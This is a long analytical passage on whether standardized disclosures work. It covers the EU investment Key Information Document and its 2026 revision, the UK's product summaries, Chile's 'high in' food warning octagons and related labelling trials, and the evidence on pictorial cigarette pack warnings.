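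A fund's reported trading costs could even be negative, because the original method compared the price at which a trade went through with the market price when the manager sent the order. If a manager orders a share when the market price is 100 euros, and the fund pays 99.50 plus a commission of 10 cents, the calculated cost is −40 cents, although the fund paid a commission and gained only because the market moved. Such movements may cancel out over thousands of trades, but a particular fund's figure could still look absurdly low.

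All three are failures of measurement, so clearer writing would not have fixed them. Someone who fully understood the original scenarios could have made a worse choice than someone who ignored the document.

### Do investors understand it?

The European Commission had the consultancy London Economics and the polling firm Ipsos test possible layouts on consumers in 2015, before the format was final. It commissioned a second test when the supervisors were reconsidering the scenarios. The Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020) describes this second test, an online experiment with 7,684 people in five countries.

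Participants saw versions of the KID for funds, structured products or insurance products. Some versions added probabilities to the future scenarios, some added past performance, and some used illustrative scenarios, which are worked examples of what the product might pay. Participants answered questions about the document, such as how likely a scenario was and what would happen if they left the investment early or the provider went bankrupt. They also chose between products and tried to identify which had less predictable returns, which had higher expected returns and which guaranteed certain conditions.

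Two thirds of participants chose the best product, whatever the product type or version of the KID. Changes in presentation affected what people understood more than what they chose. Only 10% correctly understood the information about probabilities, but including it helped people tell products apart by their features and improved their answers to the comprehension questions for funds and insurance products. Perhaps a percentage beside each scenario helps people see that one product is less predictable than another, even if they can't explain what the percentage means.

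Showing past performance had mixed effects. It helped people spot products with guarantees and answer the comprehension questions. People also seemed to realize that past results don't predict future ones, which is reassuring because the usual objection to showing past returns is that people will expect them to continue. The illustrative scenarios made no notable difference. The most complicated versions, which combined probabilities with the fullest account of past performance, seemed to do worse, apparently because readers had too much to take in.

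The experiment suggests that many people can use a KID when a researcher gives them one. But unlike the loan experiment in Mexico and Peru, it compared versions of the KID only with one another, so we can't tell from it whether the format works better than an ordinary sales brochure.

Neither consumer test could have caught the main fault in the scenarios, because the tests could only show whether participants understood the forecasts. Checking whether the forecasts were any good would have meant running the formula on old data and comparing its results with what happened next. That calculation takes little work, and the years before 2000 and 2008 would have been obvious places to start.

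### What people buy

Outside a test, an investor may see the KID only after an adviser has recommended the product, or may receive it as one of many attachments. The law requires sellers to provide it "in good time" before the purchase, but investors don't have to open it. So the two-thirds figure is probably an upper limit on the share of investors who would choose well because of the document, and the true share could be far lower.

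The closest experimental evidence on choices with money at stake comes from the United States. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (2011), by John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, tested the US Summary Prospectus, a short standardized document for funds. University staff chose portfolios using either the full legal prospectuses or the summaries, and were paid according to the portfolios' performance. The summaries saved them time but had no detectable effect on their choices. People did not avoid funds with high sales charges even when they were investing for only a month and avoiding those charges was the one sure way to do well.

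This is discouraging for the KID, although the summary had no equivalent of the 1 to 7 risk score, and a simple score can move a lot of money. In March 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating funds' sustainability with one to five globes. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman found in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019) that the lowest rating led investors to withdraw more than 12 billion dollars, while the highest brought in more than 24 billion. They found no evidence that the top-rated funds performed better. Morningstar's customers were already using its ratings to pick funds, which may explain much of why the globes had more effect than a document that arrives with the paperwork. Still, the result suggests that an error in the KID's risk score would matter a lot if investors ever paid real attention to it.

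Europe could have learned more from introducing the KID in stages. Insurance and structured products got it in January 2018, but most ordinary retail funds kept an older two-page document until the end of 2022. A study could compare sales of cheap and expensive products in each group before and after its own start date. The comparison would be imperfect, because the older fund document already had a risk score from 1 to 7 and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but it would still provide more evidence about purchases than another comprehension test.

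### Brussels keeps the template, London drops it

The European Parliament approved a revised KID on November 12, 2026, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026), a note from its research service, EPRS. The revision is part of the Retail Investment Strategy, a package meant to get more households to invest. More than 70% of EU citizens have never invested in financial products, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a press release from Renew Europe, the political group of the Parliament's lead negotiator, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin. She said the new document would give simpler information to people without a master's degree in finance.

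The main addition is a section called "Product at a glance". Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a law firm summary, says it will include the product type, risk score, total costs, recommended holding period and whether the product offers insurance benefits. The three-page limit stays, so everything else has to fit into less space. If readers stop after the first section, the risk score and its weaknesses will matter more than they do now.

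In December 2025, Simmons & Simmons' *EU RIS View* (2025) reported that negotiators had agreed that the KID should show past performance by default and future performance scenarios only in exceptional cases. They had also agreed to delete the "comprehension alert", a warning that a product is not simple and may be hard to understand. Linklaters' later summary describes looser wording on performance, under which the KID may include past performance where it is meaningful, and also future scenarios that use realistic data and plausible assumptions. The details will be set in technical rules, which is where the original scenarios went wrong.

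Providers will also have to supply the KID in a machine-readable format. In a joint statement, the Council of the EU's *Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), the EU institutions say this should make it easier to build online comparison tools, and the Commission promises to report by the end of 2030 on whether an EU-wide tool is feasible. The machine-readable format may be the most useful change, because a comparison site can process thousands of KIDs for an investor who would struggle to read five. But if a site sorts products by a faulty number, it would spread the error to more investors.

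Electronic KIDs may also be "layered", with some information behind a click. Few people in Svirsky's experiment clicked to learn about their own privacy, so it is safest to assume that most readers will see only the top layer. Most of the changes will apply two and a half years after official publication, or around mid-2029.

On the same day, the Parliament rejected a companion directive, by 15 votes according to Renew Europe. The directive would have required firms to compare their products' costs and performance with those of similar products, and to stop selling any they couldn't show were worth the money. It would also have tightened the rules on commissions and on social media influencers who promote investments. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reported that opponents saw too much bureaucracy and too little protection. EFAMA, the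 European fund industry's association, had urged members to vote against the package, arguing in its *Open letter to MEPs on RIS* that the package added complexity and legal uncertainty.

A better form passed and restrictions on what firms may sell did not, which fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument. The fit is imperfect because the directive also contained disclosure rules, including a standard template for costs. For now, European investors will get a clearer account of expensive products without the new checks on whether those products should be on sale.

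The United Kingdom, by contrast, has moved to a more flexible format since leaving the EU. In December 2025 the FCA published final rules for what it calls consumer composite investments, which replace both the KID and the older fund document with a product summary. The new regime began on April 6, 2026 and takes full effect on June 8, 2027, according to the FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025). The law firm CMS explains that the rules still standardize the core figures but let firms decide on the form and presentation, in the hope that consumers will engage more. Another law firm, Burness Paull, notes that firms must exercise their judgement carefully and document it. The regime relies on the Consumer Duty, a general British rule that firms must work towards good outcomes for their customers.

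There is a good case for Britain's decision to let firms explain each product in the way that suits it, especially after a template that made some firms publish forecasts they distrusted. But Peru also let lenders design their own loan statements, and those worked no better than brochures. British firms do have a duty to care whether customers understand them, and the FCA can ask to see their reasoning. After June 2027, researchers can compare British summaries with European KIDs for the same funds, and it should become clearer whether these safeguards are enough to stop firms from putting awkward figures where few people look.

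## Do front-of-package food warnings work better than numeric nutrition labels?

A nutrition panel is a numeric label, a small table on a food package that lists calories, sugar, sodium and other contents. It might show that a cereal has 24 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Chile also requires an interpretive label on the front of that cereal, a black octagon with the words "high in sugars". Nutri-Score, a voluntary label in France and several other European countries, grades the whole product from a green A to a red E.

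Interpretive labels probably do work better than numbers, but by much less than laboratory experiments suggest. Chilean households bought less sugar after octagonal warning labels appeared on packages. Some shoppers switched to products without octagons, and manufacturers changed many recipes to avoid them. The same law also restricted advertising and banned sales in schools, so the drop in sugar purchases can't be attributed to the octagons alone.

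Numeric labels on their own have had modest effects. *Demystifying CO2* (2025), a paper on lessons from food labels for carbon labels, concludes that US nutrition labels raised people's knowledge more than they changed what people ate. A Cochrane review of 25 studies on calorie labelling by Clarke and colleagues (2025) found that people chose about 1.8% fewer calories when they saw the count, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

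### Chile's limits

Chile's Congress approved its food labelling law in 2012, and the law took effect in June 2016. A packaged food must carry one octagonal warning for each limit it exceeds, up to four. The government has tightened the limits twice. *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two phases, and *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* (Quintiliano Scarpelli, Pinheiro Fernandes and colleagues, 2020) gives the final limits.

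| | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solid food, per 100 g** | | | |
| Sugar | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Calories | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Saturated fat | 6 g | 5 g | 4 g |
| Sodium | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
| **Drinks, per 100 ml** | | | |
| Sugar | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| Calories | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Saturated fat | 3 g | 3 g | 3 g |
| Sodium | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |

The law covers only products with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. Plain oats exceed the calorie limit but don't carry an octagon.

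All solid foods face the same limits, which keeps the rule simple but makes the octagon useless for comparing products in some categories. Nearly every chocolate bar has one, for example. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) found that 59% of spending in Walmart's Chilean stores went to categories in which virtually all products had an octagon or virtually none did. Lawmakers had considered separate limits for each category, but decided that these might confuse shoppers, because a cookie without an octagon could look as healthy as a yogurt without one.

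### Designing the octagon

Chile's original plan was a traffic-light label like the United Kingdom's, with a green, yellow or red mark for each nutrient. In focus groups, Chileans found it hard to understand and tended to average the colours. Food companies also opposed it and wanted a numeric label showing how much of a guideline daily amount each product contained.

Reyes, Garmendia and colleagues designed a replacement in the last five months of 2012 and described the process in *Development of the Chilean front-of-package food warning label* (2019). They started with group discussions among teenagers and women who did the household shopping, then asked 14 experts to comment on 24 drafts. They used this feedback to make 15 new designs and put each on a yogurt of an invented brand. Interviewers outside 30 supermarkets showed each design to 40 women, 600 in all.

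Two designs went on to a survey of 700 women: a stop sign with the words "Excess of sugar", and a hand with the same words and a warning that the product may cause diabetes. The stop sign did slightly better. Without prompting, 83% of women noticed it, compared with 80% for the hand. Women said they would buy 77% less of their usual yogurt if it had the stop sign and 70% less if it had the hand. The designs differed in both shape and wording, so either could explain the difference. People in the group discussions had asked for more detail, including causes and consequences, but simpler designs tended to do better in the surveys. Women also found three separate signs easier to see and understand than one sign listing three nutrients.

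The law didn't allow "excess of", so the researchers had to change the wording at the end to "high in", although some participants had pointed out that this could sound like praise, as in "high in vitamins". The government ran a campaign to explain the new meaning and banned companies from using the phrase as a selling point. In the government's later surveys, over 90% of consumers understood the octagons, and 40 to 50% said they used them when shopping.

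The surveys tested comprehension carefully, but they had no comparison package without a warning and asked only what people intended to buy. The 77% cut is far larger than any change seen in shops.

### What households bought

The longest evaluation, by Taillie and colleagues, followed the purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. It used an interrupted time series, with the three years before the law as the baseline. The table shows how purchases in the law's second phase, which began in July 2018, differed from the level projected from the pre-law trend. All figures are per person per day.

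| | "High in" products | Other products | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −51.6 calories (−23.0%) | +15.1 (+7.1%) | −36.2 (−8.3%) |
| Sugar | −30.4 calories (−36.8%) | +8.3 (+35.4%) | −21.3 (−20.2%) |
| Sodium | −85.8 mg (−21.9%) | +10.7 mg (+7.3%) | −73.5 mg (−13.8%) |
| Saturated fat | −6.4 calories (−15.7%) | +1.4 (+11.8%) | −5.0 (−9.6%) |

The totals for all products matter most, because a product could move in or out of the "high in" group. The researchers applied the final 2019 limits to every year and updated the nutrition data as recipes changed. If a juice maker cut its sugar below the limit, the juice stopped counting as a "high in" product, even if the same families kept buying it. The 37% drop in sugar from "high in" products therefore overstates how much less sugar people bought. Sugar from all products fell by 20%, or about five grams a day, which is a little more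 than a teaspoon.

Nearly all of that came from drinks. Sugar from solid food fell by about 3%, too little to distinguish from no change. Taillie and colleagues suggest that drinks are easier to reformulate and that people in Chile can replace sugary drinks with tap water. Sodium from solid food fell by about 14%.

Poorer and richer households cut their total calories by similar amounts, 8.0% and 8.9%, which counts against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's suspicion that food labels mostly help educated people. The change also lasted three years, though total calories fell 8.8% in the first phase and no further in the second.

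It is hard to say how much of this the octagons caused, because the evaluation measures the combined effect of the law's measures. From the start, the law also banned companies from marketing "high in" products to children under 14 and from selling them in schools. In 2018 it added a ban on advertising them on television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., regardless of audience, and television advertisements for these foods fell by 63%.

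The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. When the researchers used only the last 18 months before the law, the drop in calories from solid food shrank or reversed and was no longer statistically significant. The drop for drinks got smaller but remained clear. *An evaluation of Chile’s Law of Food Labeling and Advertising* (Taillie, Reyes and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by much of the same team, used an 18-month baseline and a somewhat different model. It estimated that calories from all drinks fell by 7.5% in the first year and a half, while the later study put the drop in the first phase at 20.3%.

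No baseline length is obviously correct. A longer baseline gives a steadier trend, but the researchers had no supermarket nutrition data from before 2015 and filled the gap with later figures and a commercial database. The households in the sample also became more educated over time, and adjusting for that may not have removed its whole effect. It seems safe to conclude that people bought less sugar in drinks, but the results for calories from solid food are much less certain.

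### When the octagon is news

Studies of individual products better isolate the label's effect. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereal using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. Of 94 cereals, 55 got an octagon for calories, and 21 of those got another for sugar. Sales of cereals with octagons fell by 26% relative to cereals without them, and the gap hadn't closed by March 2018, when the study period ended.

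That figure is the change in sales of labelled cereals relative to unlabelled ones, so each switch from one to the other counts twice. If sales of labelled cereals fall by 5% and sales of unlabelled ones rise by 5%, the relative change is about 10%.

To find out why people switched, the researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, what they thought each cereal contained. Their guesses matched the true values fairly well for sugar (a correlation of 0.76) but poorly for calories (0.26). Among the labelled cereals, demand for those that respondents thought were low in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. Demand for those they thought were high in calories fell slightly and recovered within six months.

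The researchers explain this with a model in which a shopper picks the cereal with the highest value of

taste − α × price − φ × expected sugar and calories

Here α is how much the shopper minds paying, and φ is how much they mind the harm to their health. The shopper knows the taste and the price but must guess the nutritional content. An octagonal warning rules out every guess below the limit, so it changes the shopper's mind most when their guess was low.

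Suppose a shopper thinks a granola has 300 calories per 100 grams, give or take 40, and a chocolate cereal has 390, give or take 40. (These numbers are invented, and "give or take" means one standard deviation of a bell curve.) The shopper then sees that both packages carry an octagonal warning for more than 350 calories. Once the shopper rules out values below 350, their estimate for the granola rises by 69 calories, to 369. Their estimate for the chocolate cereal rises by only 12, because they already thought it was probably over the limit.

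Other products fit this pattern. Barahona and colleagues found that people's beliefs about sugar in soft drinks were almost perfectly accurate, with a correlation of 0.94, and that soft drinks with octagons lost only about 10% relative to those without. Octagons made no noticeable difference to candy sales. Cereal's share of breakfast spending was 9.9% both before and after the law, so shoppers chose different cereals but didn't swap cereal for eggs or fruit. Accurate beliefs may not fully explain the small effect on soft drinks, since people who like regular cola may dislike the diet version, whereas cereals come in many degrees of sweetness.

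The advertising rules applied to all labelled cereals, so they don't easily explain why demand fell most for the ones people had misjudged. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* (Araya, Elberg and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. Products with octagons reached shelves at different times in the weeks before the legal deadline, and the study used those differences to isolate the label's effect. Demand for cereals fell when the octagon appeared. According to both papers by Barahona and colleagues, the same study found no effect for chocolates and cookies, which everyone already knows are sugary.

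This complicates the idea that interpretive labels work by triggering a quick reaction, as in Bubb's influencing mode. If people were just recoiling from a black stop sign, the label should have reduced demand for chocolate as much as for granola. It seems to have worked mainly because people learned something new from it, although the panel on the back already contained the same information.

### Recipes just under the limit

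Manufacturers responded too, and their response may have mattered about as much as the shoppers'. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* (Reyes, Taillie and colleagues, 2020) compared supermarket products from before the law with products from early 2017. The share that exceeded at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% in less than a year. Among milk drinks it fell from 32% to 2%, but savoury snacks didn't improve. Results were similar for the 1,915 products sold both before and after the law, so product turnover doesn't fully explain the change.

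Most of the changes took place close to the limits. Barahona and colleagues found that 27 cereals were above the sugar limit in 2016. By 2018, nine of them had dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Of 55 cereals, 13 went below the calorie limit, eight of them to right at 350. Average sugar in cereal fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%.

Craswell's ∂r/∂s, the amount by which buyers' beliefs change when a product improves, helps explain the clustering. In 2016, a company that cut a cereal's sugar from 40 grams to 30 still had to print the octagon, so the label didn't show buyers the improvement. A company that cut sugar from 23 grams to 22 could remove the octagon, but the label then gave it no reason to cut more until the government lowered the limit. In principle, a nutrition panel reflects every gram removed, but it only informs the shoppers who read it.

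Using data from 2021, Barahona and colleagues found that when the limits were lowered, products clustered again below them. This happened mostly with drinks and yogurt, where sweeteners can replace sugar cheaply. Nearly every yogurt above the first limit dropped below it, compared with about 5% of cookies. Sugar gives cookies bulk as well as taste, and they may crumble without it. Coca-Cola took enough sugar out of Fanta and Sprite to lose the octagonal warning, but some soft drinks kept their recipes, probably because their makers already sold a sugar-free version.

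Even a fixed format can leave the discloser some choice. Quintiliano Scarpelli and colleagues note that each company may choose whether to declare its dairy products solid or liquid. In 2016, a yogurt with 12 grams of sugar per 100 grams or milliliters needed a warning octagon if declared liquid but not if declared solid. When Reyes and colleagues treated all yogurts as solids, none exceeded the law's first limits even before it took effect.

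The longest comparison of recipes has a related weakness, because it relies on manufacturers' own figures. Quintiliano Scarpelli and colleagues compared the declared contents of 476 common products in 2013 and 2019. The share of sugary drinks that would need a sugar octagon under the final limits fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers put compliance with Chile's food label rules at only 70 to 80%. False declarations are unlikely to explain such a large change, but the octagon depends on the accuracy of the numeric panel it was meant to improve on.

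Barahona and colleagues calculated how much sugar Walmart customers bought per dollar, then repeated the calculation as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe, to separate shoppers' choices from recipe changes. With the actual recipes, sugar fell from 27.3 grams per dollar to 24.9, or 9%, and calories fell by 6%. With the 2016 recipes, both still fell, but by less, so shoppers and manufacturers both contributed.

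In the cereal model, if shoppers had reacted to the octagons and companies had done nothing, people would have eaten 6.8% less sugar from cereal and gained a benefit equal to 1.1% of what they spent on it. Letting companies adjust their prices reduces that benefit slightly, because cereals without octagons become more expensive. Letting them change their recipes as well raises it to 1.8%. That figure assumes that reformulated cereals taste the same, and is too high if they don't or if the replacement ingredients have drawbacks. Chile's law has no warning for sweeteners, and people bought more of them in drinks after it took effect.

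In the model, the best limit is lower than the one that would tell shoppers most about the products on sale, because a lower limit gives companies more reason to improve their recipes. Setting the limit with companies in mind reduces sugar in the model by an additional 38% and makes the benefit to consumers 20% larger.

### Comparing labels in real shops

Chile kept the numeric panel on the back of the package when it introduced the octagonal warning on the front, so the Chilean studies show the effect of adding a warning to a numeric label. To find out which kind of front label works best, researchers have to assign different labels at random.

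Most such experiments take place online or in a laboratory. In their account of the octagon's design, Reyes and colleagues cite several in which the octagon did better than traffic lights or guideline daily amounts at attracting attention, helping people understand the product and steering them towards healthier choices. Small differences in design can have conflicting effects. In *A comparative assessment of two different front-of-package nutrition label designs*, Khandpur, Mais and Martins (2022) showed 1,384 adults in Brazil either a black triangle or a box with a magnifying glass, both with "high in" wording. People who saw the triangle picked out the healthier of two products 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the magnifying glass, but people who saw the magnifying glass were slightly more inclined to stop buying the product.

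The largest test in real shops suggests that results like these greatly overstate how much labels change what people buy. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, tested four labels in 60 French supermarkets for ten weeks. Each label went to ten randomly chosen stores, and 20 stores had none. They put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products and analysed nearly 1.7 million purchases. On average, the effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies.

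Nutri-Score did best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% but had no effect on purchases of the rest. Shoppers apparently responded to good grades but not to bad ones. Dubois and colleagues found that Nutri-Score worked better in categories where products varied more in quality, which makes sense for a label that ranks products. Its voluntary status is therefore a concern, because companies with poor grades can leave them off, as American makers of fatty salad dressings once did with nutrition labels.

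The other three labels in the trial show that a label doesn't beat numbers just because it offers a judgement. Pierre Chandon, who worked on the trial, ranks Nutri-Couleurs, which used traffic-light colours, first among the three. He puts Nutri-Repère second. It was the closest to a numeric label, with bars showing how much of a daily reference amount a portion contained. He ranks SENS last, although it was interpretive and advised people how often to eat the product.

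*Effects of interpretive nutrition labels on consumer food purchases* (Ni Mhurchu et al., 2017) reports a New Zealand trial in which 1,357 shoppers used a phone app that displayed a label when they scanned a product's barcode. Some saw an interpretive label, either traffic lights or a star rating, and others saw the ordinary nutrition panel. Over four weeks, the healthiness of their purchases didn't differ significantly between the groups, although shoppers found the interpretive labels easier to understand. Shoppers had to scan a product to see the label, which removed the main advantage of putting it on the front of the package, where people see it without effort.

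Neither trial tested a black warning. Like other field experiments, they also couldn't measure reformulation, which helped make Chile's drinks less sugary.

### The American proposal

In January 2025 the FDA proposed requiring a black-and-white "Nutrition Info" box on the front of most packaged foods in the United States. The box would show how much of the recommended daily limit for saturated fat, sodium and added sugars one serving contains, as a percentage and as "Low" (5% or less), "Med" or "High" (20% or more). It would therefore combine a numeric label with an interpretive one. The FDA had tested several designs on nearly 10,000 adults, and this one did best at helping them identify healthier products, but that result doesn't show whether it would change what people buy.

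The public comment period ran until July 2025. Companies wouldn't have to do anything until the FDA issued a final rule. Under the proposal, most large manufacturers would then have three years to comply.

Flexner, Zaltz and colleagues estimated in *Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing mandatory front-of-package nutrient disclosures* (2025) that "high in" warnings could prevent or delay about 97,000 to 137,000 deaths in the United States, mostly from heart disease and strokes. They got the lower figure by assuming that Americans would respond as Chileans did in the first 18 months. They based the higher one on pooled results from experiments and similar studies, in which warnings reduced the sugar in people's purchases by 7.3%, sodium by 7.8% and saturated fat by 16.3%.

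Both figures are probably too high. For the lower one, Flexner and colleagues attributed the whole change in Chile to the labels, including the effects of the advertising and school rules, which the FDA's proposal doesn't contain. They also applied the reductions to everything Americans eat and drink except alcohol and supplements, although restaurant meals and fresh food wouldn't carry the warnings. Some of the researchers work for groups that campaign for such labels. The FDA's box also differs from the warnings they modelled, because a sugary cereal could get "Low" for saturated fat, "Low" for sodium and "High" for added sugars. Chile dropped its traffic light partly because people averaged marks like these.

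The box may still do well at getting companies to change their recipes, because it has two cut-offs for each nutrient where Chile has one. The "High" cut-off for added sugars is 10 grams per serving, a fifth of the 50-gram daily limit, so a cereal with 11 grams would be "High" and one with 9 grams would be "Med". If American companies behave like Chilean ones, many cereals will end up with just under 10 grams.

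## Do pictures on cigarette packs work better than text?

Cigarette packs in most countries carry a picture warning, such as a photograph of a gangrenous foot, next to a short text about the harm. American packs still carry only text, usually on the side. In experiments, pictures do better than text at getting smokers to notice the warning, think about quitting and try to quit. It is much less certain that they make many people stop. The largest trial found a small rise in short-term quitting, while smaller ones found no change in smoking. Governments that introduced pictures often raised taxes or restricted smoking at about the same time, which makes the effect of the pictures hard to isolate.

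A Chilean cereal maker can remove the octagonal warning label from its product by changing the recipe, but every brand of cigarettes has to carry the warning whatever the manufacturer does. Cigarette warnings can therefore only help by changing the behavior of smokers or of people who might start.

### What a picture adds

Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so they learn little from a sentence saying that cigarettes cause cancer. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a 2023 trial of daily Marlboro smokers, found that participants scored an average of about 6 out of 8 for correct beliefs about the risks at the start.

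Supporters of pictures expect them to work in another way, by catching the eye and causing an unpleasant feeling that becomes associated with the pack and makes the warning easier to remember. Someone who smokes 12 cigarettes a day reaches for a pack more than 4,000 times a year, and the reminder comes just as they are about to smoke. A gruesome pack also gives friends and children something to comment on.

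Most of these steps have decent evidence behind them. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments covering 33,613 participants and found that pictures held attention better than text, provoked stronger emotions and increased intentions to quit. Few of those experiments measured smoking. *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015) tested the psychological steps over four weeks with modified packs. Smokers who reacted to the pictures with more negative feelings also saw smoking as riskier and were more inclined to quit.

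### Two trials that seem to disagree

In the best-known trial, Noel Brewer and colleagues recruited 2,149 adult smokers in North Carolina and California (*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, 2016). *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, a later paper using the same participants, describes the procedure. Smokers brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes each week for four weeks. Staff put picture warnings on the top half of the front and back of some people's packs, and text warnings on the side of others'. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group said they hadn't smoked for at least a week.

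*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 357 daily smokers in San Diego who weren't ready to quit. After a month with their usual packs, participants bought cigarettes from the study's website for three months. One group kept getting ordinary American packs. The second got packs with Australian pictures of gangrene, a newborn baby and throat cancer, and the third got plain olive packs with the usual American text warning.

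The picture group thought more about quitting and got less enjoyment from their cigarettes, but they didn't smoke measurably less.

| After three months | Ordinary pack | Picture pack | Blank pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadn't smoked for 30 days | 4.7% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Change in cigarettes per day | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.4 |

Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference between the groups.

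These results can be reconciled because most attempts to quit fail. An Australian study that the FDA once cited also found more quit attempts after large pictures appeared on packs, but no link with short-term success. Strong and colleagues also studied only smokers who had said they weren't ready to quit, which excluded the people most likely to act on a warning.

The San Diego trial was also too small to detect an effect like Brewer's. If pictures led an extra 1.9% of smokers to stop, a group of about 115 would contain two more quitters. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes roughly 2,000 people per group. The trial's margin of error for quitting runs from a large reduction in the odds to almost a fourfold increase, and Brewer's result is well within it. The Marlboro trial, which found no effect of pictures on the number of cigarettes smoked, had only 184 participants. Whichever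 warning they got, they also smoked about three more cigarettes a day than before, so something about the study itself was affecting their behaviour.

Brewer's trial relied on smokers to report their own quit attempts, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The picture warnings were also larger and better placed than the text warnings, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of the pictures. A large text warning on the front might have narrowed the gap in quit attempts.

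Participants in San Diego could avoid the pictures by buying ordinary packs elsewhere, and they got about half their cigarettes that way. The twice-daily text messages about smoking may also have acted as a warning, since even the group with ordinary packs thought more about quitting as the study went on. Both problems would make the pictures look less effective than they are.

The two trials together suggest that pictures prompt some extra attempts to quit and perhaps a few extra successes. A 2021 review, *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, summarizes a second paper by Brewer's team, published in 2019, on why the pictures had an effect. The pictures drew more attention, stronger reactions and more conversation, but "changed almost no belief or attitude measures". They seem to have moved some people to act on what they already believed, which is close to what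 Bubb's argument about the influencing mode predicts.

### What happened in whole countries

From the start of 2001, Canada required pictures on half of the front and back of cigarette packs. The share of Canadians aged 15 or over who smoked fell from 24% in 2000 to 22% in 2001 and 21% in 2002. But Canada also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking in public places during those years, and the FDA conceded that it couldn't attribute the fall to the pictures.

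Researchers have tried to separate the causes by comparing Canada with the United States, which had no pictures. In 2011 the FDA estimated that pictures would lower the American smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which it couldn't distinguish from zero. In 2014 Jidong Huang, Frank Chaloupka and Geoffrey Fong reworked the analysis and estimated a reduction of 2.9 to 4.7 points for Canada, at least 33 times as large. They showed that the FDA's estimate depended heavily on modelling choices, such as adjusting for cigarette taxes rather than prices.

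The larger estimate probably includes some of the effect of Canada's other policies. It would mean that pictures cut Canadian smoking by more than a tenth, which seems too much given that only two more people in every hundred went a week without smoking in Brewer's trial. National warnings could have a larger effect than the trial found, because they last for years and may stop teenagers from starting, which no trial of existing smokers can measure.

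Other national studies are inconclusive. Strong and colleagues cite one analysis of Canadian data that linked pictures to less smoking and another, covering 60 countries, that found no such link. Countries that adopt pictures tend to differ from the rest in other ways, including how seriously they take tobacco control, so a simple comparison between countries will make the pictures look more effective than they are.

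Australia's results are harder still to interpret. When it introduced pictures in 2006, television advertisements showed some of the same diseases. In December 2012 it became the first country to require plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours, and it enlarged the pictures at the same time. A year later it began a series of large tax increases. The government's review attributed about a quarter of the subsequent fall in smoking, or 0.55 percentage points, to plain packaging and the larger pictures combined. In the San Diego trial, picture packs reduced smokers' enjoyment of their cigarettes but blank packs did not, which is weak evidence that the pictures mattered more.

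### When smokers stop looking

Even shocking pictures become familiar, and so does text. Tobacco researchers call this form of habituation wear-out. According to *Young Adults’ Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*, the Federal Trade Commission concluded in 1981 that the single American warning was overexposed, outdated and abstract. Congress replaced it in 1984 with four rotating texts, which are still on American packs more than 40 years later.

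Pictures seem to lose their impact more slowly than text. The 2021 review describes a study by Borland and colleagues (2009) that followed smokers in several countries. Both kinds of warning lost some of their impact, but Canada's pictures kept more of it than the text warnings then used in Britain. Pictures don't always lose impact, at least over a few years. In another study in the review, by Anshari and colleagues (2018), smokers in Canada and Mexico noticed the pictures more as time went on, while the negative feelings the pictures caused grew in Australia and faded in Mexico.

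The usual remedy is rotation. Australia divided its pictures into two sets and switched between them every year. The US law on picture warnings would require manufacturers to display the warnings at random and about equally often over the year, and to rotate them in advertisements every quarter. Even with eleven warnings, someone who smokes a pack a day would still see each one about 33 times a year. Governments also have to replace the pictures from time to time, but Canada kept its first set for about a decade.

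Canada has since become the first country to require a warning on each cigarette, where it is harder to avoid. The rules took effect in August 2023 and were phased in. The paper around the filter carries a short text in English and French, such as "Poison in every puff". One aim is to reach teenagers who get single cigarettes from friends and may never handle the pack. The same rules introduced new pack warnings and required periodic rotation, so it will be hard to tell from national smoking figures what the warnings on cigarettes achieve by themselves.

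### Can the US government require a frightening picture?

In 2009 Congress ordered nine new text warnings, each with a colour picture, for the top half of the front and back of every pack. None has appeared on a pack, because tobacco companies have challenged both of the FDA's attempts to carry out the law. For years they mainly argued that the pictures violated the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak.

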